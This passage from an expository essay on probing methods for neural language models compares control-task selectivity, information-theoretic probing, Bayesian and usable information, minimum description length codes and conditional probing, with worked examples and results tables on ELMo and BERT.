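The MLPs' biggest advantage over the linear probes was in distinguishing adjectives from nouns when the word came before another noun. In "rental equipment", for example, the MLPs tagged "rental" as an adjective, matching the treebank, while the linear probes tagged it as a noun.

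The linear probes were much better than the MLPs at tagging singular proper nouns (NNP in Taylor, Marcus and Santorini's list of treebank tags). The MLPs often tagged them as plural proper nouns (NNPS), typically in company names ending in "s", such as "Dataproducts", or on words like "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." Hewitt and Liang suspect that an MLP detects signs of a plural and signs of a proper noun separately and then combines them, which a linear probe is less able to do. If so, the MLP, which is the less selective probe, may predict a category that it has built from separate features instead of one that ELMo represents.

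This explanation needs more support than the errors provide, because a linear probe can combine the two signs as well. Let p be 1 for a proper noun and −1 for a common noun, and let s be 1 for a word that looks plural and −1 for one that doesn't. If a probe can read both linearly, it can use these scores:

singular common noun: −p − s

plural common noun: −p + s

singular proper noun (NNP): p − s

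plural proper noun (NNPS): p + s

"Systems" has p = 1 and s = 1, so the linear probe gives NNPS the highest score and makes the same mistake as the MLP. The explanation works only if at least one of the signs is hard for a linear probe to read, which Hewitt and Liang didn't test.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) draw the opposite lesson, that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train because it gives the best estimate of how much information a representation contains. The MLP was more accurate overall, so in their view the linear probe gives a wrong reading of ELMo more often, regardless of how the two probes handle company names.

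Pimentel and colleagues are only narrowly right by the count of wrong tags, since the linear probe got about 2.8 per cent of the tokens wrong and the MLP 2.7. Hewitt and Liang were more concerned with whether a tag, right or wrong, comes from a distinction that ELMo makes. The MLP's success with "rental" doesn't answer this, since the MLP could have memorised that annotators tend to call that word an adjective. The linear probe's success with "Systems" is better evidence that ELMo's activations distinguish such names from real plurals, but it doesn't explain why the MLP failed to use the difference.

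The data can't show which probe more faithfully reflects what ELMo represents, because both sides compare the probes with the treebank's tags and have no independent record of ELMo's representations. It would help to separate errors on familiar words from errors on words absent from the training text, because a probe can't have memorised tags for words it never saw.

The disagreement may matter less than it seems for choosing a probe. In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction between a rich representation and a probe that learns the task. But they found that control tasks and Pimentel and colleagues' alternative criterion led to largely the same choice of probes.

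### Comparing ELMo's layers

Several earlier studies found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second, which suggests that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang probed both layers and a baseline, an untrained network of the same type that used random weights to combine ELMo's trained word vectors with their context. In the table, the simple probe is linear for parts of speech and bilinear for dependency edges, and the MLP has one hidden layer.

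| Task and representation | Simple probe, accuracy | Simple probe, selectivity | MLP, accuracy | MLP, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, untrained | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| Part of speech, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |
| Dependency edges, untrained | 79.9 | −4.3 | 86.5 | −9.0 |
| Dependency edges, first layer | 89.7 | 6.7 | 92.5 | −1.0 |
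| Dependency edges, second layer | 84.5 | 6.2 | 89.5 | 1.4 |

With a linear probe, part-of-speech accuracy is 0.6 points higher on the first layer than on the second, but selectivity is 5.4 points lower. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer, being closer to the word vectors, may preserve word identities in a more readable form. Its higher accuracy would then come from word identity rather than from a better representation of parts of speech.

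The control accuracies, calculated from the table by subtraction, fit the first half of this explanation. The linear probe learned 75.7 per cent of the arbitrary labels from the untrained network, 71.2 from the first layer and 65.2 from the second, so words are evidently harder to identify in the second layer. The second layer's selectivity is 5.4 points higher than the first's only because control accuracy fell by 6.0 points while accuracy on the real task fell by 0.6. The higher selectivity is therefore no evidence that the second layer represents parts of speech better. It also doesn't prove that the probe on the first layer used word identities to predict the real tags. In the blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt writes that the result is consistent with the explanation but "does not confirm" it.

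With the bilinear probe, the first layer is slightly more selective than the second, 6.7 to 6.2, so the paper overstates its results in saying that the second layer is more selective with every probe on both tasks. Differences this small may be noise, since the same probe on the first layer scored 89.0 per cent in the earlier experiment and 89.7 in this one, apparently with the same settings. When Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech comparison with a two-layer MLP, the more accurate layer varied with the random seed.

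Selectivity matters more when comparing ELMo's second layer with the untrained network. The MLP's tagging accuracy was 97.0 per cent on the second layer and 97.1 per cent on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang attribute this near-tie to word identities being harder to read from the second layer, and conclude that the probe there must have relied on something ELMo learned in training. The linear probe's results support this argument somewhat, since it identifies words much less well from the second layer than from the untrained network but tags slightly better. The argument is weaker for the MLP, which could learn 88.2 per cent of the arbitrary labels from the second layer and so could still have relied on word identities to tag.

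Pimentel and colleagues again blame the probe, arguing that if an MLP finds no advantage for the second layer over the baseline, researchers need a more complex probe to avoid misjudging what ELMo has learned. They add that the linear probe's result shows only that ELMo's information may be more accessible. That is a fair limit on what a linear probe can establish, but they wrongly describe the baseline as ELMo's representation of word types. The baseline uses an untrained network, which also passes on information about neighbouring words, as Zhang and Bowman found. Voita and Titov's two-layer MLP reached only 93.7 per cent from the word vectors alone. A near-tie with the baseline's 97.1 per cent is therefore much weaker evidence against the second layer than a near-tie with word types would be.

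Hewitt, Ethayarajh, Liang and a colleague tested the word-identity explanation more directly in *Conditional probing* (2021). They trained one linear probe on ELMo's context-free word vector and another on the same vector joined to the vector from a contextual layer. The second probe always has access to the word's identity, so whether a layer preserves that identity doesn't affect its score. They measured how much adding each layer's vector reduced the probe's cross-entropy, in bits per word.

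In the usual comparison of separate probes, the first layer improved on the word vector by 0.20 bits and the second by 0.16. When both probes also received the word vector, the improvements were 0.22 and 0.20 bits on a set of 17 broad tags, and 0.21 and 0.20 on finer English tags. The first layer stayed slightly ahead, but easier access to word identity accounted for about half to three quarters of the original gap between the layers, an imprecise estimate because the figures are rounded to two decimals. For dependency labels, which name the relation between a word and its parent, the first layer's lead shrank only from 0.18 to 0.13 bits, so word identity explains much less of it.

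Hewitt and colleagues found a clearer version of the part-of-speech pattern in RoBERTa, a language model with twelve contextual layers. Probes given only a layer's output suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. When the probes were also given the word vector, they showed that the information that depends on context persisted much deeper, and that only what the word vector already contained had faded. Li and Subramani later saw a similar pattern in English-language models. Linear probes became less accurate with depth at identifying a word's dictionary form, but their accuracy for its inflection stayed at about 90 per cent or higher.

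## The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel and colleagues define probing as estimating mutual information, and therefore advise always using the most accurate probe. They also derive a stranger result from this definition, that a network's representations of a sentence carry exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself.

### Mutual information and the probe's error

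Let T be the property, such as a word token's part of speech, and R the token's representation. The entropy H(T) measures in bits how uncertain the tag is for someone who hasn't seen the representation:

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

Two equally common tags have an entropy of 1 bit. The 16 tags in Pimentel and colleagues' English data, some much more common than others, have an entropy of 3.61 bits. The conditional entropy H(T | R) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows R, and the mutual information is the difference:

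I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Nobody can calculate H(T | R) directly, because it depends on the true probability p(t | r) of each tag given each vector. A probe supplies its own probabilities, q(t | r). Its cross-entropy in bits, H_q(T | R), is the average of −log₂ q(t | r). Multiplying and dividing by p(t | r) inside the logarithm splits it into two parts:

H_q(T | R) = average of −log₂ p(t | r) + average of log₂ [p(t | r) / q(t | r)]

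H_q(T | R) = H(T | R) + KL(p ‖ q)

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average number of extra bits that the probe's wrong probabilities cost. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the probe's probabilities are the true ones. The cross-entropy is therefore at least as large as H(T | R), which gives

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

The two sides differ by KL(p ‖ q). Since I(T; R) and H(T) don't depend on the probe, a probe with a lower cross-entropy has a smaller KL term, so its bound is closer to the true mutual information.

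Suppose nouns and verbs are equally common, and a representation has only two possible values. One value goes with a noun 90 per cent of the time and the other with a verb 90 per cent of the time. H(T) is 1 bit, H(T | R) is 0.47 and the mutual information is 0.53. A probe that always gives the likelier tag a probability of 0.6 has a cross-entropy of 0.80 bits, so its bound is 0.20. A probe that gives the likelier tag 0.8 has a cross-entropy of 0.52 and a bound of 0.48. Both probes tag 90 per cent of the words correctly. Strictly, the argument supports choosing the probe with the lowest cross-entropy, which need not be the one with the highest accuracy.

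Hewitt and Liang asked whether a high score means that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy. A probe can learn to predict T from R only to the extent that R carries information about T, so they see learning the task and finding the structure as the same thing.

### Why the sentence already has the information

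The data-processing inequality is a standard result of information theory. For any function c,

I(T; R) ≥ I(T; c(R))

Computing c(R) from R can lose information about T but can't add any, because anyone who has R can work out c(R). A network computes its representations from the sentence S, so they can't carry more information about T than S does.

Pimentel and colleagues add one assumption about BERT, a language model whose vector for each word depends on the words on both sides. They assume that BERT never produces the same vector for two different sentences, or for two positions in a sentence. Then there is a function BERT⁻¹ that recovers the sentence from its vectors, and applying the inequality twice gives

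I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S)

The first and last terms are equal, so the middle one must equal them too.

Mutual information doesn't account for how hard information is to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) compares a plain text with its encrypted version. With unlimited computing time, anyone could work out either text from the other, so both have the same mutual information with anything a reader might want to predict, such as the topic. In practice, a reader can predict the topic from the plain text but learns almost nothing from the encrypted one. Hewitt and colleagues give a simpler example, a representation that assigns each sentence its own whole number. These numbers have the same mutual information with every grammatical property as BERT's vectors do.

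Measured by mutual information, BERT therefore does "contain" syntax, but so do the string of letters it received, each of its layers, and an untrained network that keeps its inputs distinct. So mutual information can't show that training taught a network any grammar, or that one layer represents grammar better than another.

The theorem assumes that the vectors are unique. Pimentel and colleagues call this assumption mild because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, so vectors drawn at random would almost never coincide. This shows that every sentence could have its own vector, but a network doesn't draw vectors at random. A network that output only each word's part of speech would break the assumption constantly. The argument also ignores the limited precision with which computers store numbers.

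*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) later gave better evidence, though for a different kind of model, the decoder-only transformer, which reads from left to right as GPT-2 does. It proved that, with randomly drawn starting weights, two different prompts have zero probability of producing the same vector at the last token, and that ordinary training doesn't change this. The proof requires smooth components, and deliberate choices such as coarse rounding can break this guarantee. The paper also reported billions of comparisons on six language models, which found no two prompts with the same vector, and presented an algorithm that recovers the exact text from the vectors of all its tokens.

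These models also show that the assumption can fail for single words. A left-to-right model gives the third word the same vector in any two sentences that begin with the same three words, because it computes that vector from those words alone. The vector can carry less information about the word's part of speech than the full sentence does. The theorem still holds for the whole sequence of vectors.

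Belinkov writes that the case for complex probes depends on the uniqueness assumption, but the bound above holds for any representation. The assumption actually weakens the case, because if the vectors carry exactly as much information as the sentence, a researcher can estimate that amount with the best available tagger and ignore the network.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that, on their definition, looking for syntax in these representations is "nonsensical". Hewitt and colleagues instead conclude from the same theorem that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing. Their reading is more persuasive, because the definition allows unlimited work to extract information from the vectors, including any work the network has already done. In Alain and Bengio's example, the hexadecimal code for a picture of a lion contains all the information in the picture, but looking at the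 picture is still useful.

### Control functions and gain

Pimentel and colleagues still wanted a baseline. A control task replaces the labels, whereas their control function c replaces the representation with something simpler. They define the gain as the information lost in the replacement:

G(T, R, c) = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

The gain can't be negative, by the data-processing inequality. The control functions reduce a token's vector to its word type and then look up a fixed vector for that type, so "love" gets the same vector in "love is blind" and "greed can blind love". The gain therefore measures what context adds to the word alone.

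If the vectors are unique and the probes are perfect, this gain equals I(T; S | W), the information that the sentence S gives about the tag T when the word type W is already known. This quantity does not depend on the network. Pimentel and colleagues admit that a perfect probe would therefore measure how much English tags depend on context and reveal nothing about BERT.

In practice, a researcher trains one probe on the representations and another on word vectors, then subtracts the first probe's cross-entropy from the second's. Hewitt and colleagues point out that this is the usual comparison with a word-vector baseline.

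### Eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues applied the method to a multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages. One control function used fastText vectors, which depend partly on a word's spelling, and the other used one-hot vectors, which only identify the word. For each estimate, they trained 50 MLP probes with randomly chosen settings, kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data, and measured its cross-entropy on a test set.

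They probed for parts of speech and for dependency labels, such as "subject" or "object". For dependency labels, the probe received the vectors of the word and its parent. The table lists the estimated gains in bits, with the languages ordered by the amount of their training data for parts of speech.

| Language | Training tokens | Part of speech, gain over fastText | Part of speech, gain over one-hot | Dependency label, gain over fastText |
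|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Korean | 295,899 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| English | 203,762 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Finnish | 162,584 | −0.06 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | −0.03 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Basque | 72,869 | −0.06 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | −0.13 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | −0.11 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
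| Telugu | 5,082 | −0.00 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.26 |

BERT beat fastText on parts of speech in only five of the eleven languages, and its largest gain, in Korean, was 8.8 per cent of the tags' entropy. It beat fastText on dependency labels in every language, with gains from 1.2 per cent in Turkish to 12.2 per cent in English. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that BERT doesn't seem to encode much more about syntax than a simple baseline.

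The percentages understate BERT's advantage on dependency labels because they are shares of the total entropy, most of which the words alone remove. In English, the labels have an entropy of 4.48 bits. The fastText probe leaves 1.00 bit of uncertainty and the BERT probe leaves 0.45, less than half as much. Accuracy rises from 78 per cent with fastText to 91 per cent with BERT. The finding about parts of speech is more convincing, and it agrees with the high scores of look-up tables on English.

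Six of the estimated gains are negative (Telugu's rounds to zero), although true gains can't be. Each cross-entropy is too high by its own probe's KL term, so

estimated gain = true gain + KL(fastText probe) − KL(BERT probe)

In Turkish the estimated gain is −0.13 bits. Since the true gain is at least zero, the BERT probe's error must exceed the fastText probe's by at least 0.13 bits. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning from limited data. Consistent with this, the three languages with the most training data all have positive gains. Marathi, which has the least, also has a positive gain, but its test set has only 412 tokens.

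The positive estimates are no more reliable, because the same two errors affect them. A single probe's bound can only understate the mutual information, but the difference between two bounds can be too high or too low. The table shows how large the errors can be. FastText and one-hot vectors both identify the word, so in theory they carry the same information about its tag, and BERT's true gain over each should be the same. In Tamil, however, the estimated gains are −0.11 bits over fastText and 0.99 bits over one-hot vectors. A one-hot vector gives the probe no help with a word absent from its training data, whereas a fastText vector can resemble those of known words. The estimates therefore depend heavily on how easily a probe can learn from each kind of vector, a factor that measuring mutual information was supposed to exclude.

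### What is wrong with memorising?

Pimentel and colleagues also argue that control tasks are too trivial and too unlike language to be a good comparison, because they have no ambiguous words and a look-up table solves them as well as anything can. But Hewitt and Liang left out ambiguity on purpose, since a task with contextual labels would have measured more than memorisation.

Choosing probes for high selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to penalise memorisation, because knowing a language involves memorising a great deal, most obviously its words.

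The answer depends on whether the network or the probe did the memorising. A network may have learned which French nouns are feminine, a largely arbitrary fact about each word, and placed their vectors together. A simple probe could then find the group from some of the nouns and label others it had never seen, without being good at memorising. Selectivity counts against a probe that has to learn each noun's gender separately from its training labels. But if the network had stored the genders in such a scattered way that only a powerful probe could read them, a preference for selective probes could hide something the network had learned.

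### Are the two criteria the same?

Zhu and Rudzicz defend Hewitt and Liang's dichotomy by rearranging the equation for cross-entropy:

H_q(T | R) = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q)

A low cross-entropy can result from high mutual information, which they identify with a rich representation, or from a small KL term, which they identify with a probe that has learned the task. But if every sentence has its own vectors, I(T; R) is the same for every network, so any difference between the networks' scores comes from the KL term and not from a richer representation in this sense.

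They also argue that selectivity and gain are nearly equivalent as ways to choose a probe. If a researcher measures selectivity in cross-entropy instead of accuracy, then for probes on the same representation

selectivity = constant + KL(control task) − KL(real task)

gain = constant + KL(control function) − KL(real task)

Zhu and Rudzicz assume perfect randomisation, which makes the control labels independent of the representation and the control function's output independent of the real labels. In either control, a probe can then learn only the overall label frequencies, and the two control terms become irrelevant.

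Neither assumption fits the original experiments. Hewitt and Liang's MLPs learned most of the control labels from ELMo's vectors, so the labels weren't independent of the representation. Similarly, a word's part of speech can often be predicted from its fastText vector. The control terms therefore measure real differences between probes, and the proof covers only idealised versions of the two methods.

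Zhu and Rudzicz's conclusion is also stronger than their experiment supports. They trained probes with over 10,000 combinations of settings, ranked them by selectivity and by gain, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They call this high agreement because switching between accuracy and cross-entropy within either method gives correlations that are just as low, from 0.06 to 0.18. It seems fairer to say that none of these rankings agree much.

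The two criteria lead to more similar general advice, which is to use a small weight decay and, usually, a smaller probe, though probes with one hidden layer of 40 to 80 units did better than the simplest ones. Belinkov calls the criteria "almost equivalent", which is too strong for this evidence.

### Information for someone who has to learn

A year later, Pimentel and Cotterell, who had both worked on the original paper, changed the definition in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021). They trace the odd results to mutual information, which assumes an observer who already knows all the true probabilities. Labelled examples and a network that makes patterns easier to find don't help such an observer, but they do help a probe, which starts without knowing those probabilities.

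They replace the observer with a Bayesian agent, which starts with a prior, a set of initial beliefs about how labels relate to representations, and updates it on a data set d_N of N labelled examples. The Bayesian mutual information is

I_θ(R → T | d_N) = H_θ(T | d_N) − H_θ(T | R, d_N)

Both terms are cross-entropies. The first is the agent's average error, in bits, when it predicts labels without the representation, and the second is its average error when it uses the representation.

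The data-processing inequality no longer holds. Suppose the agent doesn't know a town's average temperature and has to predict from a reading whether a day was warmer than average. If someone subtracts the average from each reading, the agent's predictions improve, although the subtraction adds no information in the ordinary sense. A network can likewise transform its input into a form that lets a probe predict more accurately.

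Information can also make an agent's predictions worse. Suppose two fair coins land independently, but an agent wrongly believes they match two thirds of the time. Its error on the second coin is 1 bit before it sees the first coin and 1.085 bits after, so the Bayesian mutual information is −0.085 bits. The earlier framework had to treat negative values as estimation errors, but here they measure how much the agent's error increased.

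With unlimited data and a probe that can represent the true probabilities, the new measure approaches ordinary mutual information. The 2020 theorem therefore still holds as a limiting case, and researchers can compare how quickly different representations approach that limit.

Pimentel and Cotterell drew such learning curves for English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish, training probes on anything from a single example to a whole treebank. On parts of speech in English, random word vectors gave much less information than fastText when data were scarce, but slowly approached fastText's level as data increased. ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, gave the most information in English when data were plentiful. With very few examples of dependency labels, probes overfitted the long vectors of BERT and its relatives, so these gave negative information, while fastText gave positive information.

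These curves formalise Zhang and Bowman's experiment with smaller training sets. Using the most accurate probe also no longer gives a single answer, since the best representation can change with the amount of data. Pimentel and Cotterell still don't want to penalise large probes, and instead limit what a probe can learn about the task by limiting its training examples.

In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues accepted that probing makes sense only with some constraint on the probe. They proposed that a probe should have the same form as a part of the network, so that it measures what that part could extract. They built one like an attention head, the component through which a transformer combines information from different words, and trained it to predict the dependency tree of a whole sentence. In English, the probe extracted 28.0 of an estimated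 31.2 bits about the tree from BERT's vectors, and far less from an untrained network. But none of BERT's own attention heads computed weights that closely resembled the trees, so it remained unclear whether BERT uses this information.

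## Measuring how easily a property can be extracted

A probe's accuracy doesn't show how many labelled examples the probe needed or how complex it had to be. Zhang and Bowman showed the effect of the first by training probes on less data, and Hewitt and Liang showed the effect of the second by using smaller probes, but they had to choose the amount of data and the probe size by hand. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov measure both the effort and the probe's errors in bits and add them together.

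### Sending labels to someone who has the representations

A sender and a receiver both have the representations x₁, …, xₙ of n word tokens, but only the sender has the labels y₁, …, yₙ. She wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If there are K possible labels and she uses the same number of bits for each token, the total is n log₂ K. For the 950,028 training tokens and 45 tags of the Penn Treebank, that is about 5.2 million bits.

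She can do better if both of them have the same trained probe. A label to which the probe gives probability p then costs −log₂ p bits, which is 0.15 bits for a probability of 0.9 and 3.3 bits for a probability of 0.1. The sum over all tokens is n times the probe's cross-entropy. But the receiver can't train this probe without the labels, so the sender has to convey the probe too. The description length is the combined cost, and it is short only if the probe predicts well and is cheap to convey. (Nobody transmits anything in practice. Researchers only calculate how long the message would be.)

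The variational code charges for the probe's weights directly:

L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − average over θ from β of Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

θ stands for the weights, α is the distribution the two people assumed for the weights beforehand, and β is a narrower distribution found by training. The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the probe, and the second is the number needed to encode the labels. Suppose α spreads a weight evenly over some range. If the weight must be known to within a 1,024th of that range to make the predictions, encoding it takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. If its value doesn't matter, β can stay as broad as α and the weight takes no bits. Training minimises the sum of the two terms, so it makes a weight more precise only when this saves more bits on the labels than it adds to the probe.

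The online code never transmits the weights. The two people agree on the probe's design, its starting weights and its training procedure. The sender transmits a first block of t₁ labels at the full price, and both then train the same probe on that block. She uses this probe to encode the second block, both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on:

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their representations)

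where θᵢ are the weights after training on the first i blocks. The table works through an invented set of 1,000 binary labels. The random labels are those of a control task, so a probe can memorise them.

| Labels in the block | Labels the probe has learned from | Bits per real label | Bits for the block | Bits per random label | Bits for the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
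| 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.95 | 95 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.3 | 60 | 0.8 | 160 |
| 600 | 400 | 0.1 | 60 | 0.4 | 240 |
| Total: 1,000 | | | 270 | | 595 |

Without any learning, encoding either set of labels would take 1,000 bits. The probe predicts the real labels well after only a few hundred examples, so encoding them takes fewer than half as many bits as encoding the random ones.

The length of the online code also accounts for the probe, but not as a separate term. A probe trained on all 1,000 real labels might need 0.1 bits for each, or 100 bits in total. The other 170 bits in the online code are needed because it starts without that trained probe, and Voita and Titov interpret them as the part of the code length due to the model.

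### Real tags, random tags and untrained networks

Voita and Titov reran Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo, using an MLP probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 holds ELMo's context-free word vectors. The table gives accuracies in per cent and code lengths in kilobits (kbits).

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Variational code, real | Variational code, random | Online code, real | Online code, random |
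|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe is more accurate on the random tags, but the real tags have the shorter code. The paper's text says that the random tags' codes are generally at least twice as long, but they are 1.6 to 1.7 times as long at layer 0 and five to six times as long at the other two layers.

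At layer 0, a trained probe can predict the random tags more accurately than parts of speech. A layer 0 vector is the same for every token of a word, so no probe can use it to distinguish the noun "walk" from the verb, whereas the random tags never depend on context. Voita and Titov conclude that accuracy gives the wrong result here and code length the right one, which is a little too dismissive of accuracy. The code lengths show that the random tags take more learning. Some of the extra length is unavoidable, since nothing predicts a word type's random tag in advance and every code must use some bits for each type.

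The variational code also shows how large a probe each task needs, because Voita and Titov chose a prior that removes unnecessary units during training. At layer 1, the probe for real tags kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers, while the probe for random tags kept 272 and 260.

To test whether the results depend on the probe, Voita and Titov tried ten designs, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, eight of the ten probes were more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the real tags had the shorter code with all ten. The variational code length for the real tags ranged only from 159 to 163 kbits, while the length for the random tags varied more, from 254 to 336 kbits. None of the ten designs was linear, so the evidence for stability covers a fairly narrow range of probes.

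The code for the real tags was also clearly shorter at layer 1 than at layer 2 with all five random seeds. This still doesn't settle which layer represents parts of speech better, because the code for the random tags was shorter at layer 1 too, and word identity may again explain part of the difference.

In a second experiment, Voita and Titov used seven tasks to compare ELMo with an untrained network that again started from ELMo's trained word vectors. The table lists five of the tasks, with accuracies in per cent and online code lengths in kbits. The trained and untrained columns are for layer 1.

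| Task | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, untrained | Code, word vectors only | Code, trained | Code, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8 | 95.7 | 462 | 192 | 294 |
| Type of phrase | 86.4 | 77.6 | 1,149 | 570 | 1,081 |
| Dependency label | 94.0 | 90.3 | 175 | 74 | 106 |
| Semantic role (who did what to whom) | 91.9 | 84.4 | 381 | 212 | 365 |
| Whether two expressions refer to the same thing | 92.9 | 90.7 | 60 | 51 | 65 |

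On parts of speech, the trained network's accuracy is 2.1 points higher, while the untrained network's code is 53 per cent longer, so code length makes the difference much easier to see. But the two measures nearly always favour the same network. Accuracy was higher for the trained network in all fourteen comparisons (seven tasks, two layers), and its variational code was shorter in thirteen. The exception was the last task in the table at layer 2, where the code was 54.3 kbits long for the untrained network and 56.8 for the trained one.

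The variational and online codes mostly rank representations in the same order, but their lengths can differ considerably. For types of phrase, the untrained network's code is 877 kbits long with the variational method and 1,081 kbits with the online method. A researcher therefore has to choose a code, and then choose a prior for the variational code or a training procedure and block sizes for the online code.

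### How many labels to send

Description length also depends on the size of the data set. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) explains this with a curve that plots a probe's cross-entropy loss on new data against the number of training examples. An ordinary probing score is one point on this curve, and online description length is the area under it up to n examples. If the curves of two representations cross, their ranking by either measure can depend on n.

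Their theoretical example uses a label that is the parity (odd or even) of an unknown subset of d input bits. One representation supplies a copy of the label that is wrong, say, 10 per cent of the time, and the other supplies the raw bits. The noisy copy gives 90 per cent accuracy immediately but never more. The raw bits are almost useless at first, but somewhat more than d examples are usually enough to identify the subset by solving linear equations, after which every prediction is correct. The noisy copy is therefore the better representation only when the data set is small.

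The same thing happened with ELMo and parts of speech. With 461 examples, layer 0 had the shortest code, 12 per cent shorter than layer 1's, but with 474,838 examples its code was 76 per cent longer than layer 1's.

Whitney and colleagues propose that researchers first choose a loss ε that counts as solving the task, and then measure the cost of reaching it. With L(i) for the loss after i examples,

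surplus description length = Σᵢ max(0, L(i) − ε)

In the example of 1,000 labels, a target loss ε of 0.2 bits gives the real labels a surplus of 0.8 × 100 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.1 × 200 = 130 bits. The last block adds nothing because its loss is below the target. On the random labels, the loss is still 0.4 at the end, above the target, so the sum of 395 bits is only a lower bound. A simpler measure, ε sample complexity, is the number of examples a probe needs to reach the target.

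With a target of ε = 0.1 on ELMo, the probe needed about 238,000 examples from layer 1 and 475,000 from layer 2, and never reached it from layer 0. With only 461 examples, the method gave lower bounds for all three layers. These bounds are better than a premature ranking, but the researcher has to choose ε as well as the probe and its training procedure.

### Usable information

Xu and colleagues leave the cost of learning out and restrict the kind of predictor instead. They start from a predictive family V, a set of allowed predictors such as all linear probes. With T for the property and R for the representation, as before,

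H_V(T | R) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(t | r) that any f in V can reach

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

H_V(T) is the same minimum for predictors that ignore R. The difference between the two minimums is called usable information, or V-information. It can't be negative, because every family has to include predictors that ignore R, whereas Pimentel and Cotterell's Bayesian version can be negative.

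For the four words from the first section, the usable information depends on the family of probes. The two nouns are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the two verbs are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The best linear probe gives each label a probability of one half for every word. Its cross-entropy is 1 bit, the same as without the representation, so the usable information is zero. For a family of MLP probes, the usable information is 1 bit.

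Now suppose the network's next layer computes the product h₁h₂, which is 1 for both nouns and −1 for both verbs. A linear probe can separate these values perfectly, so the information it can use rises from 0 to 1 bit. The mutual information was already 1 bit, and no computation could have increased it. Usable information can grow as a network processes its input, just as decrypting a text makes it more informative to a reader. Researchers want to detect this growth when they compare layers.

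If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains linear predictions with normally distributed errors of a fixed size, usable information is proportional to R², the share of variation that a linear regression explains. Xu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the likely error when usable information is estimated from a sample. The limit is lower for simple families, and for typical families it halves when the sample is four times as large.

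Usable information depends on the family of probes, and the theory doesn't determine which family to use. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property, which must be justified on other grounds. They also note that usable information doesn't measure how quickly a probe learns. A representation from which a linear probe needs a million examples to learn the property can have as much usable information as one from which it needs a hundred. Description length is a better measure of this kind of effort.

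### What a layer adds to a baseline

Subtracting a baseline's score from a layer's score can be misleading when the layer and the baseline contain different information about the property. In an invented language where nouns and verbs are equally common, the word alone determines the tag for 90 per cent of tokens, and both tags are equally likely for the other 10 per cent. A baseline B that identifies the word supplies 0.9 bits about the tag. A layer R that gives the correct tag for the ambiguous tokens and a zero for all the others supplies 0.1 bits. The subtraction gives 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 bits, although the layer contains exactly the information that the baseline lacks.

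Conditional probing, the method that Hewitt and colleagues used to compare ELMo's layers, avoids this by giving the baseline to both probes:

I_V(R → T | B) = H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | B, R)

In the example, the baseline leaves 0.1 bits of uncertainty and the pair leaves none, so the layer adds 0.1 bits.

On ELMo, the method narrowed the gap between the two contextual layers for parts of speech, but it made little difference for properties that depend less on a word's identity. The first layer's lead over the second stayed at 0.01 bits for named entities and fell from 0.05 to 0.04 bits for sentence sentiment.

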